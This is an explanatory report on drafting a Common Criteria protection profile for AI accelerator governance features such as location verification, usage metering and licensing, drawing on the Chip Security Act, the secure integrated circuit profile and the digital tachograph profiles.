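# Writing a Common Criteria protection profile for AI chip governance features

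## What a protection profile is, and what AI chip governance features do

A protection profile (PP) sets out what a class of product must protect, against whom, and under what conditions. Profiles follow the Common Criteria (CC), the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 for specifying and evaluating the security of hardware, firmware and software. Government agencies and industry groups have written profiles for products such as operating systems, mobile phones, network equipment and printers. Because a profile isn't tied to a particular product, any maker can build to it, and buyers can compare products that laboratories have evaluated against the same profile.

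AI chip governance features are functions that researchers and legislators have proposed for accelerators, the data centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Location verification would help prove where a chip is, usage metering would count the work it does, and licensing would stop it from working properly unless someone kept renewing its permission. These functions serve someone other than the chip's owner. The verifier is the party that relies on the chip's reports, which may be a regulator, the chip's maker or a treaty body. The holder is the party in physical possession of the chip, and may want those reports to be false. The Common Criteria offer an established way to test whether a product withstands an opponent, and the work starts with a protection profile because the opponent must be defined first.

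### Who does what

Government agencies usually write protection profiles, either alone or in working groups with product makers and laboratories. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American certification scheme, writes many of them. Its recent *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026) covers servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets.

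The developer is the company that makes a product and wants a certificate for it. It writes a security target (ST), the counterpart of the profile for that one product. The ST defines the target of evaluation (TOE), which is the exact hardware, firmware and guidance that the certificate will cover. A developer may write an ST that isn't based on a profile, though government buyers often insist on a profile.

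An evaluation laboratory, usually a private company paid by the developer, reads the design documents, checks the guidance, repeats some of the developer's tests and tries to break the product's security. A certification body, in most countries a government agency, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. NIAP is the certification body for American evaluations and also writes protection profiles.

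All four serve the buyer. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of the standard's first part, treats "consumers" and "risk owners" as one audience. This is right for most products, since whoever uses the product loses if it fails. With a governance feature, however, the verifier bears the risk for a chip that someone else holds.

Two editions of the standard are in circulation. The nations that recognise one another's certificates published the Common Criteria (2022), known as CC:2022, in five parts, and NIAP's platform profile follows it. In May 2026, ISO and IEC replaced their own text of Part 1 with a version that revises terminology, adjusts some rules on modular profiles and corrects mistakes. The chapters on profiles, assumptions and conformance are in the same order in both editions.

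### The parts of a profile

A protection profile and a security target have the same basic structure. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from the evaluation company atsec, divides a security target into an introduction, conformance claims, a security problem definition, security objectives, requirements, and a rationale that connects these parts. An invented profile for hotel-room safes can show what each part does.

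The introduction describes the type of product and defines its boundary. For the safe, the target of evaluation is a steel box with a bolt, a keypad and the firmware that checks the code. The wall behind it and the hotel's front desk are outside that boundary. The conformance claims then name the edition of the Common Criteria that the profile uses and any other profile it builds on. They also state how closely a security target must follow the profile.

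The security problem definition comes next and has three lists. The first is of threats, each with an attacker, an asset and a harmful action. For example, a thief enters the room and tries codes until the safe opens. The second is of organisational security policies, which are rules that apply whether or not a threat justifies them, such as the hotel's rule that every opening with the master code must be recorded. The third is of assumptions, which are conditions in the product's surroundings that the author takes for granted, such as that the safe is bolted to a wall and that the manager who knows the master code is honest. NIAP's platform profile has nine threats, nine assumptions and no policies. A rule that a government imposes on the holder of a chip would fit most naturally as a policy.

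Security objectives are short statements of how to address the items in the three lists. The product must meet some of them (the safe blocks its keypad after repeated wrong codes), and its environment must meet the others (the hotel's installer fixes the safe to the wall). Authors may leave out the product's objectives and trace the requirements directly to the threats. NIAP did this in the platform profile, which has objectives only for the operational environment.

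Requirements turn the objectives into standard clauses. Functional requirements, which come from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, describe what the product must do. For example, FIA_AFL.1 covers failed logins and leaves the number of attempts and the response blank. The author of the safe's profile might fill in five wrong codes and a fifteen-minute block. If the catalogue has no suitable entry, an author can define a new one, as NIAP did for platform firmware integrity, for example. Assurance requirements, which come from Part 3, specify the evidence required: which design documents the developer must hand over, how much the laboratory must test, and how strong an attacker it must imitate.

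The rationale shows that nothing in the problem definition lacks an answer. For the safe it would fit in a small table.

| Entry in the problem definition | Answer | Who has to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: a thief tries codes | Block the keypad after five failures | The safe |
| Policy: record master-code openings | Keep a log with times | The safe |
| Assumption: bolts hold the safe to a wall | Install it according to the guidance | The hotel |
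| Assumption: the manager is honest | Choose and supervise the manager | The hotel |

### Assumptions and conformance

Nobody tests the last two rows. The laboratory checks that the author has stated each assumption clearly and matched it with an objective for the environment, then takes the assumption as true. A certificate therefore does not show how secure the product is when an assumption is false. If a thief unscrews the safe from the wall and drills it open at home, the certificate stays valid, because the laboratory examined a safe that was attached to a wall.

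Real profiles rely heavily on such assumptions. NIAP requires no extra physical protection for a server in a physically secure data centre because it assumes the building provides it. A developer can choose a stricter use case in the same profile, which drops that assumption and adds protections against tampering. Every use case still assumes that administrators are trustworthy, and NIAP writes that the platform "is not expected to be capable of defending against a malicious administrator".

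Trusting the administrator is reasonable for an ordinary buyer, because the administrator works for the buyer, but the administrator of a smuggled accelerator works for the smuggler. NIAP also expects administrators to act in the best interests of the platform's owner, and an engineer who defeats a location check on the owner's orders meets that expectation. The assumption can therefore be true while the certificate is useless to the verifier. ISO/IEC make the general point in their introduction that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties the laboratory examined and the methods it used. Much of the work in drafting a profile for a governance feature is treating the chip's holder as a threat instead of assuming the holder can be trusted, and then finding out whether any chip can meet the resulting requirements.

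The standard lets an author choose among three kinds of conformance. Under strict conformance, a security target must contain everything in the profile and may add to it. Under demonstrable conformance, it may use different wording or a different solution if the developer shows that the result is equivalent to the profile or more demanding. Under exact conformance, it must contain what the profile requires and may add only options that the profile offers.

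NIAP's platform profile lists graphics processing units as typical platform components, so a server full of accelerators could come within its scope. But NIAP requires exact conformance and allows no add-on modules, and the foreword of the Common Criteria explains that exact conformance keeps an evaluation from going beyond the claimed scope. A server maker could still build in a location check and sell it, but a certificate for this profile could not cover the check, so a verifier who wanted assurance about it would need another document.

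### Location verification, usage metering and licensing

Location verification establishes where a chip is, or at least that it is not in a forbidden place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning, geofencing (which restricts what a chip does outside set boundaries) and ping-based checks, in which a remote server exchanges signals with the chip. In a typical ping-based design, the chip replies with an attestation, which is a statement signed with a key held inside the chip. A fast enough reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Proponents want location verification for export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that it would allow better-targeted controls and give honest owners a cheap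 way to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers.

Usage metering keeps a protected record on the chip of how much computing it has done, and reports that record to a verifier. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critique of such schemes from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, says that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a version in which users would report processing data to manufacturers. Proponents like that a verifier could check the chip holder's account without seeing the work itself. CNAS (2024) reasons that if the report comes from a secure area of the chip, the verifier can trust it and the user need not hand over sensitive data.

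Licensing makes a chip's operation depend on permission that expires. In the CNAS version, a security module ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The licensing authority can withhold renewal from an owner who obtained the chip in breach of export controls or who refuses a legally required inspection. The research organisation RAND proposed a variant called offline licensing, also described by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in which each licence covers a limited amount of processing. Such a chip has to meter its own processing, so a weakness in the meter also weakens the licence.

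### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is the feature closest to becoming law. Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would have the US Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the bill's purpose was to deny adversaries access to computing power (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*).

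On 28 June Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-July there was a move to add three export control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Scott's committee that smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that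 leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, with the text of the package still to come. As of 5 December 2026 the act is not law.

The committee's bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the list in full:

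- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the department considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

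Only the ping-based check in the bill is clearly a function of the chip. The bill uses "attestation" to mean a company's declaration about its stock, not the signed message that engineers call an attestation. It does not mention usage metering, and a count of operations would not by itself show which country a chip is in.

The amendment also specifies that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This partly addresses the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's worry that lawmakers would go on to demand kill switches, but it does not ban the department from requiring them. The text therefore does not mandate licensing, and it includes location verification only as an option and only in a form that runs on the hardware already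 in the chip.

The deadlines are later than in the first version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the committee's text with the May 2025 version, and the June amendment keeps the later dates. Periods run from enactment unless the table gives another starting point.

| Step for the Commerce Department | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
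|---|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, with the reporting duty optional |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Require stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

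Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment, and that "periodic" audits give a dishonest holder time to move chips before inspectors come. The second objection also matters for protection profiles, because if inspections are weak, verification depends more on evidence from the chip itself.

Neither the "reliable verification" the bill demands nor "significant confidence" has a defined measure, and the amendment names no standard for judging a mechanism. It does call for the right studies, which cover how susceptible each method is to tampering, what it would cost to defeat the method at scale, and which threat models need updating. But these are part of an assessment due two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. The department would recommend mechanisms within 210 days,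 propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year, which leaves only about three months between proposal and rule if it uses all the time allowed. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to need the equivalent of ten extra staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That estimate covers writing regulations and reports, handling licence applications and finding unlicensed exporters, but not laboratory testing of chips.

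A draft profile could fill some of this gap by giving the department a stated attacker and a list of testable requirements before it had to choose. Nvidia has announced, without waiting for the law, that it will require some cloud customers abroad to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. Standards are also needed for features other than location checks. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposal to put a tamper-protected processor next to an accelerator to enforce agreed rules, and the 2025 papers on flexHEG say that no applicable standard exists for components such as tamper protection. The gap is narrower for small security chips, because the Common Criteria already have a profile for secure integrated circuits that treats the person holding the chip as a possible attacker.

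## How the secure integrated circuit profile is written

A secure integrated circuit is a small chip that stores keys and other sensitive data and resists attack by whoever holds it. Electronic passports, payment cards and USB authentication tokens all contain one. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote the protection profile for these chips, the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025). Germany's certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), certified it as BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026. The certificate is valid from 25 February 2026 to 24 February 2036 (BSI, 2026).

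Chip makers wrote this profile for their own products. Eurosmart, the association of the European digital security industry, maintains it, and Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) gave outsiders twelve days to comment. A laboratory then evaluated the document by checking that its parts are complete and agree with one another. The profile passed, but BSI notes that the certificate is not an endorsement. Each buyer still has to decide whether the companies chose the right threats.

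### What the chip protects

The target of evaluation consists of the circuitry with its memories, the chip maker's firmware, the configuration data and the guidance documents. It does not include the "embedded software", the passport or payment application that runs on the chip. Another company usually writes that application, and the profile classes it as user data, along with the PINs, balances and keys it handles.

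A location-checking program on such a chip would be user data too. A certificate under this profile would show that the chip protects the program and runs it correctly, but not that the program is well designed. To assess the program's design, a laboratory has to do a composite evaluation, which reuses the chip's evaluation results and examines the software running on it. The profile describes a standalone chip, and a separate profile exists for secure sub-systems inside larger chips.

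Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales list three kinds of asset: the user data, the embedded software (both stored and running), and the security services that the chip provides to that software. They then name four security concerns:

- the integrity of user data, meaning that nobody alters it without permission;
- the confidentiality of user data in the chip's protected memory;
- the correct operation of the security services;
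- the quality of random numbers.

Random numbers have their own entry because a physical random number generator is the only security service that every conforming chip must offer. Software uses the numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. As for confidentiality, a chip may be unable to distinguish secret from public information, so the companies require it to protect everything in the protected memory areas except what the embedded software is written to release or change.

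These concerns fit governance features fairly well. A usage meter depends mainly on integrity, since the holder probably knows how much computing the chip has done and wants to change the figure. Attestation depends on confidentiality, because anyone who extracts the signing key can sign false statements on an ordinary computer. However, the companies write that the user, or consumer, values these assets, and a drafter would have to name the verifier instead.

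The highest-level concern is cloning, in which someone builds a device that behaves exactly like a genuine chip. A cloner needs a working copy of the embedded software, the data inside the original chip, and hardware that can do the same job. The companies don't list cloning as a separate threat because they consider it covered indirectly by the listed threats, which include theft of the data.

### The seven threats

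Inherent leakage happens during normal use. The chip's power consumption, emissions and calculation time can vary with the data being processed, so an attacker who measures them may learn a secret without opening the chip. In forced leakage, the attacker first disturbs or alters the chip so that signals that normally reveal nothing begin to carry information.

Physical probing means directly measuring signals inside the chip. The attacker may do this with the tools semiconductor companies use to find out why a chip failed. Physical manipulation means changing the circuits or the contents of memory, for instance to switch off a security function. Both usually require the attacker to study the chip's layout first.

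An attacker causes a malfunction by pushing the chip outside its normal operating conditions, such as its normal voltage, clock frequency or temperature. The chip may then skip a check or make a mistake that helps the attacker. This threat overlaps with manipulation, but the companies distinguish the two because manipulation requires a detailed understanding of how the chip is built.

The last two threats are more specific. Abuse of functionality means using functions that nobody should use after the chip leaves its maker, mainly those for factory testing. Deficient random numbers are a threat because an attacker may find statistical patterns in the generator's output, perhaps after the generator has aged or begun to malfunction.

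All seven threats end with an attacker reading data, changing data, or stopping a security service from working properly in order to do one of those things. The companies don't count tampering itself as a harm. They call manipulation of the chip "only a means to threaten user data" and add that it isn't a success for the attacker in itself. This is sensible for a payment card, since a thief who destroys a card while opening it gains nothing without extracting the key.

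For the same reason, a chip that detects a physical attack and cannot stay secure in any other way may shut down and still meet the profile's requirements. This works for a payment card, because a dead card cannot pay for anything. But suppose a secure chip sits next to an accelerator and meters its work. If the holder destroys the secure chip and the accelerator carries on computing, the holder has escaped the metering without reading or changing any user data. None of the seven threats describes this. A governance profile would need a further threat, in which the holder removes or disables the feature and keeps using the accelerator.

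### One policy and two assumptions

The profile has one organisational security policy, which requires every chip to carry a unique identification. The maker stores it on the chip at the end of production testing. The requirement is a policy because it does not defend against a particular attacker. The identification lets the maker and its customers trace individual chips through production and afterwards.

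An identification number is weak evidence for a remote verifier, because any device can copy a number and send it. The core profile requires only that the chip can store its identity, and an optional package adds the requirements for proving it.

The two assumptions deal with people other than the final user:

- After the maker delivers the chip, everyone who handles it before it reaches the end consumer follows security procedures. These prevent copying, modification, retention, theft and unauthorised use.
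- The embedded software treats its own sensitive data, especially keys, as its application requires.

The companies explain that they need the assumption about software because a secure chip cannot stop malicious embedded software from giving away or changing the data under its control. A passport authority can make this assumption true because it chooses the software for its passports, but the holder of an accelerator installs most of the software that runs on it. A drafter could therefore keep the assumption only for a program that the holder can't replace, and would need a requirement that prevents replacement.

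The profile contains no assumption about what happens to the chip in use. The companies expect that products may end up anywhere in the world, and that typically nobody can control the chip or its surroundings after deployment. They treat any physical or electrical interaction with the chip as possible. Most chips come in a package that an attacker would have to remove, which makes many attacks harder, but the companies do not rely on the package for protection.

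An author who started from NIAP's platform profile would have to delete its assumptions about administrators and buildings and replace the protection they supplied. The secure chip profile has no such assumptions. Its threats refer only to "an attacker", which includes the person who owns the card because no assumption excludes that person.

### From a threat to its requirements

The threat called "abuse of functionality" shows how the format connects its parts. The maker tests every chip before delivery, using special software and sometimes special circuits. These test features often remain in the finished chip, where the customer has no use for them but an attacker might be able to use them to read secret data.

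The profile defines the threat T.Abuse-Func by the attacker's action and four possible results. An attacker who uses functions that are off limits after delivery may read or change user data, interfere with the chip's security services, interfere with functions of the embedded software, or prepare another attack.

The objective, O.Abuse-Func, requires the chip to prevent this. It applies to the product and not to its environment, so a maker can't meet it by telling customers to be careful. The companies justify the step from threat to objective in one short paragraph that covers all seven threats. They argue that each objective mirrors its threat, so meeting the objective removes the threat. This is close to true by definition, and the harder work comes with the requirements.

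Two functional requirements meet the objective: FMT_LIM.1 (limited capabilities) restricts what the test features can do, and FMT_LIM.2 (limited availability) restricts who can reach them. The standard leaves a blank in each for a policy, and the companies fill both with the same one. Under this policy, using test features after delivery must not let anyone read or change user data or the chip's own security data, reconstruct software, or learn enough about the security functions to help with other attacks. The maker decides how to achieve this, for example by protecting the features with a password or permanently disabling them by blowing fuses on the chip.

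In the rationale, the companies explain why two requirements are necessary, one limiting what a test feature can do and the other limiting access to it. Either restriction can be imperfect if the other is enough to prevent abuse. But an attacker may be able to break the lock on a test feature by altering the chip or making it malfunction, and then it matters how much the feature can do. The companies also list six supporting requirements against leakage, physical attack and malfunction. For instance, if a password protects the test features, an attacker might obtain it by probing, so resistance to probing also protects those features.

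The standard's catalogue also lists which requirements depend on others, and an author must either include each dependency or explain its absence. FMT_LIM.1 and FMT_LIM.2 depend on each other, and the profile includes both. FDP_IFC.1, a requirement on information flow, normally depends on FDP_IFF.1. The companies left out FDP_IFF.1 and had to argue in writing that it would add nothing.

Under the assurance requirements, the developer must describe the restrictions on the test features in its design documents and test those restrictions. The laboratory must then look for ways to abuse the test features as part of its own search for vulnerabilities.

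This procedure catches listed threats that nothing in the profile counters and requirements that serve no purpose, but it cannot catch a threat the author never listed, such as a holder who disables a meter and keeps computing. The threat list in a governance profile therefore needs more outside criticism than the tables derived from it. A governance profile could reuse the integrated circuit profile's treatment of test features with few changes, since large chips also have test and debug interfaces that a dishonest holder would want to use.

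The other threats follow the same path. The core profile has twelve functional requirements in all, and eleven of them answer the threats.

| Threat | Main functional requirements | What the chip must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent leakage | FDP_ITT.1, FPT_ITT.1, FDP_IFC.1 | Keep data secret while it moves between memory, processor and other parts |
| Physical probing | FDP_SDC.1, FPT_PHP.3 | Keep stored data secret and resist physical attack |
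| Physical manipulation | FDP_SDI.2, FPT_PHP.3 | Notice errors in stored data, react to them and resist physical attack |
| Malfunction | FRU_FLT.2, FPT_FLS.1 | Work correctly within set limits and enter a secure state outside them |
| Forced leakage | Those for inherent leakage and malfunction, with FPT_PHP.3 | Block both the disturbance and the measurement that follows |
| Abuse of functionality | FMT_LIM.1, FMT_LIM.2 | Make test features useless or unreachable |
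| Deficient random numbers | FCS_RNG.1 | Produce numbers that meet a stated quality measure |

The companies had to interpret FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack, because the standard requires the product to resist by "responding automatically" and a secure chip often has no power. Without power, it can't detect or report an attack. The companies therefore count as an automatic response the permanent design features that make the chip harder to study and alter. Active detection is welcome but optional, and the companies leave any notification to the embedded software. A verifier who wants to be notified of tampering would have to add a requirement for that, and would still get no notice of an attack made while the chip was switched off.

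The twelfth requirement, FAU_SAS.1, implements the policy on identification. The companies wrote it themselves because, under the standard requirement, each audit record must include a date and time, and a secure chip of this kind has no real-time clock. This is also a problem for licensing, because a licence that expires on a certain date needs a trustworthy source of time on the chip.

### The seven phases of a chip's life

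A profile can address a danger by listing a threat, making an assumption or requiring evidence from the developer. The companies divide a chip's life into seven phases and use each method for a different part of it.

| Phase | Who does the work | How the profile deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writing the embedded software | Software developer | Assumption |
| 2. Designing the chip | Chip maker | Assurance requirements |
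| 3. Manufacturing and testing the chip | Chip maker | Assurance requirements |
| 4. Packaging | Chip maker or its customer | Assurance requirements if it comes before delivery, otherwise assumption |
| 5. Building the chip into a product | Product manufacturer | Assumption |
| 6. Loading the user's data | Personaliser | Assumption |
| 7. Use | Issuer and end consumer | Threats |

In this scheme, "delivery" is when the chip leaves its maker's control. Delivery comes after phase 3 if the maker sells bare chips or whole wafers, and after phase 4 if the maker sells packaged chips. Each security target must specify which case applies.

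Before delivery, the laboratory examines the maker's security arrangements at every site involved in development and production. The maker must track the number of wafers and chips, destroy scrap, and limit access to samples and design data. Inside Secure, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014), the previous edition, explains that the design's secrecy matters because free access to the layout would spare an attacker the effort of reverse engineering. It contrasts this with Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that security should depend only on the secrecy of the key. An appendix to the current edition warns evaluators not to accept a company's word that its staff are trustworthy.

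The profile assumes that the product is handled securely between delivery and its arrival with the user. This is reasonable for bank cards, because the bank and its suppliers want the cards to be secure. Accelerators, however, pass through server makers and distributors during that period, and in March 2026 a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted over alleged diversion. A governance profile that copied the handling assumption would assume that nobody steals, keeps or misuses an accelerator between the factory and the approved customer, which is much of what location verification is supposed to check. The profile would instead have to cover threats from delivery onward.

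### Assurance, conformance and optional packages

The Common Criteria group assurance requirements into seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. The secure chip profile requires EAL4 with three additions, written as "EAL4 augmented with ALC_DVS.2, ALC_FLR.2 and AVA_VAN.5".

EAL4 determines most of the documents and tests. The evaluators see the functional specification, the design and the implementation, and for a secure chip the companies expect the developer to provide all of the implementation. ALC_DVS.2 requires the developer to describe its site security and justify that it is good enough. ALC_FLR.2 requires procedures for receiving reports of security flaws, tracking them and sending out corrections. AVA_VAN.5 requires the laboratory to attack the chip with the skill and resources of an attacker of "high" potential, which evaluators grade using a points system.

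The EAL number alone is a poor guide to how hard the chip is to break. Ordinary EAL4 requires resistance only to a weaker attacker, and AVA_VAN.5 raises that standard. The companies chose it because they assume that highly capable people will try to attack chips in payment systems and digital signature cards. Anyone trying to defeat export controls on accelerators would probably be at least as capable.

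Some of the evidence comes from inspection. A laboratory can test whether a chip works at its highest permitted temperature, but it has no simple functional test for whether a protective layer will stop a skilled attacker. The maker therefore has to show from the layout that the protective features exist, and the laboratory attacks samples during the vulnerability analysis.

The profile's assurance claim is a minimum that products can exceed. In 2025, BSI certified a family of Infineon secure chips at EAL6 with one addition, against the 2014 edition of the profile, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. Eurosmart (2026) describes a companion document, BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026, as a set of configurations that apply stricter assurance to particular functions, such as authentication and the limits on test features.

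Not every country fully recognizes a product certificate at this level. BSI explains that members of the European recognition agreement accept one another's product certificates up to EAL4, and at higher levels in certain technical fields. The worldwide arrangement covers product certificates only up to EAL2, with exceptions for flaw remediation and for products that follow jointly developed profiles. The certificate for the profile itself has worldwide recognition, so an American agency could adopt the text without difficulty, but the arrangement would not oblige it to accept a German laboratory's high-level attack tests on a particular chip.

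The profile requires strict conformance, which permits additions, and at several points the companies invite security target authors to add threats, policies and objectives for extra services. Unlike a server maker under NIAP's platform profile, the maker of a secure chip could therefore add a location check to its security target today and have a laboratory evaluate it. But each maker would write its own version, and a verifier would have trouble comparing them.

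Functional packages solve that problem for functions that several makers offer. A package is a small set of threats or policies, objectives and requirements that a security target can include if the chip has the function. The profile has five, all optional:

- Authentication of the Security IC lets a chip prove its identity to an outside party. It answers the threat that somebody makes a false chip and passes it off as genuine.
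- Loader 1 covers a function for writing software or data into the chip on secured premises. The product manufacturer must disable it irreversibly after use.
- Loader 2 covers loading by authorised users, including in the field. It requires a protected channel, checks on the incoming data and rules about who may load what.
- Cryptographic Services covers functions such as encryption, signatures and hashing.
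- Address-based Access Control stops one program on the chip from reaching memory that belongs to another.

At least two of these would be useful for governance features. Attestation needs the authentication package. The companies point out that many electronic passports may share the same private key to protect their owners' privacy, but a verifier who wants to know which accelerator has answered needs a separate key in every chip. Any firmware updates to a governance feature will take place on the holder's premises, which calls for Loader 2. In that package the authorised user who controls the loader is trusted, so a drafter would have to give that role to the maker or the verifier, not the holder.

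The cryptographic package leaves the choice of algorithms and key lengths to whoever writes the security target, and BSI states that the evaluation of the profile included no assessment of cryptography.

### What changed from the 2014 edition

The revision was mainly meant to bring the profile into line with CC:2022. Apart from small changes in wording, it keeps the seven threats, the policy and the two assumptions from the version that Inside Secure, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sponsored twelve years earlier. Thales has since joined the sponsors and Inside Secure has left.

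The assurance claim now includes ALC_FLR.2, the requirement on handling flaws. The updated AVA_VAN.5 also requires developers to list third-party components and evaluators to search public sources for weaknesses in them. The number of packages has fallen from six to five, because a single general cryptography package replaces those for Triple DES, AES and hash functions, and a package for address-based access control has been added. The 2014 edition used an organisational policy to cover the chip's development and production, whereas the 2026 edition uses assurance requirements, which is more accurate because the laboratory does check both stages.

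The 2014 profile defined its own requirements for random numbers, limited test features, confidential storage and proof of identity, because the standard's catalogue had none that fitted. CC:2022 now includes all of these in its catalogue, and only FAU_SAS.1 is still defined in the profile itself. Requirements for new kinds of function, such as a location check or a usage meter, could start the same way, as definitions inside one profile.

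The threats could stay the same for so long because they describe classes of attack rather than particular techniques. The techniques are in a separate document on rating attacks against smartcards and similar devices, which the companies expect to change regularly as methods improve. They advise stating in each security target which version the laboratory used. Two chips certified against the same profile may therefore have faced quite different attacks, so a verifier should check the date of the evaluation as well as the level.

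Eurosmart is preparing a third version, which will include the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of digital products.

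## Existing profiles for devices whose user has a reason to cheat

The secure chip profile covers attackers who want to read or change what is inside the chip, but a dishonest holder may not need to do either. If a lorry driver detaches the sensor that measures the lorry's movement, the recorder in the cab still works correctly but stores a false signal. Profiles for recording devices have to address this kind of cheating as well as physical attack. Such profiles exist for the European Union's digital tachograph, which records driving time, and Germany's smart meter gateway, which reports energy use. Germany also requires certified security modules in electronic cash registers, whose users may want to hide taxable sales.

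### The digital tachograph

A digital tachograph records when the driver of a lorry or coach drives, works and rests, and inspectors use the records to enforce limits on driving time. *Digital Tachograph Vehicle Unit (VU PP)* (2021), sponsored by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the main part of the tachograph. This vehicle unit is a box in the cab with a processor, a memory, a clock, a printer and two smart card slots. Separate profiles cover the motion sensor, the cards and the external satellite receiver.

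Drivers, transport companies, workshops and enforcement officers each have their own kind of card, and the functions available on the unit depend on which card is inserted. For example, calibration requires a workshop card. A governance profile could copy this arrangement by giving different credentials to the accelerator's holder, its maintenance staff and the verifier's inspectors.

EU law requires a Common Criteria certificate before a vehicle unit can get type approval, so a maker cannot skip the evaluation. The profiles for the vehicle unit, the motion sensor and the satellite receiver all require EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the same level of attack resistance that the secure chip profile requires. They also add ATE_DPT.2, which requires more detailed testing of the design.

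The certificate for the vehicle unit profile is valid until 29 June 2031, according to BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2021). The older motion sensor profile expires on 18 May 2027, according to BSI's *Digital Tachograph* (2017). The EU's certification scheme refers to the motion sensor profile, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to apply it in *Digital Tachograph Motion Sensor PP Clarifications* (2025).

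The Joint Research Centre defines the attacker as anyone who tries to undermine the security policy. The attacker may have up to high attack potential and may take on any role the unit recognises. Some threats come from "human users", people who legitimately hold a card, who may use several identities or none, or drive with a unit that they know has the wrong calibration. The motion sensor's profile, Common Criteria's *Digital Tachograph*, gives a driver who interferes with the sensor as its example of an attacker.

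The main assets are the data that the unit records and the data that it exchanges with other devices, including motion and location data. The unit has to protect their integrity and authenticity. Confidentiality matters mostly for keys, design information and parts of the software. The Joint Research Centre also lists the internal clock as an asset, because a wrong time would make an otherwise accurate driving record false. A usage meter that reports computing per month would need to protect its clock for the same reason.

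### False input to a working device

Many of the threats to the tachograph also appear in the secure chip profile, such as changes to hardware or software, interference with the power supply, and test modes the maker forgot to disable. Other threats work even when the device functions perfectly.

| How the record becomes false | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Someone disconnects the motion sensor from the gearbox | Seals, inspections and a comparison with satellite data |
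| Someone connects a fake sensor, card or receiver | The unit authenticates each device |
| The driver uses a wrongly calibrated unit | Only workshops can calibrate, states approve the workshops, and officers check calibration records |
| The driver uses several cards or none | The unit records activity even without a card, and authorities issue one card per driver |
| Someone resets the clock | Only workshops can fully adjust the time, and officers check the records |

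Only the fake devices are mainly a problem for the unit itself to solve. The others need somebody outside the box to do something.

The motion sensor's connection to the gearbox is the clearest case. One functional requirement is that the sensor derive motion data only from its mechanical input. A sensor detached from the gearbox still meets this requirement, since its mechanical input really is motionless. The sensor also encrypts its exchanges with the vehicle unit, which stops anyone from altering the signal on the cable but doesn't prevent a false signal at the source. The motion sensor profile therefore has an objective for the environment, OE.Mechanical, that requires a means of detecting tampering with the mechanical connection, such as a seal. A second objective requires periodic inspection of the sensor, and a third requires regular and random checks by law enforcement.

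Newer vehicle units also compare the sensor's data with motion calculated from satellite signals, and optionally with other independent sources. A driver then has to falsify two sources consistently. This is probably the most useful idea here for accelerators, because it makes false input harder without requiring an inspector. For example, a usage meter could compare its count with the accelerator's power consumption, as long as the holder does not supply both figures.

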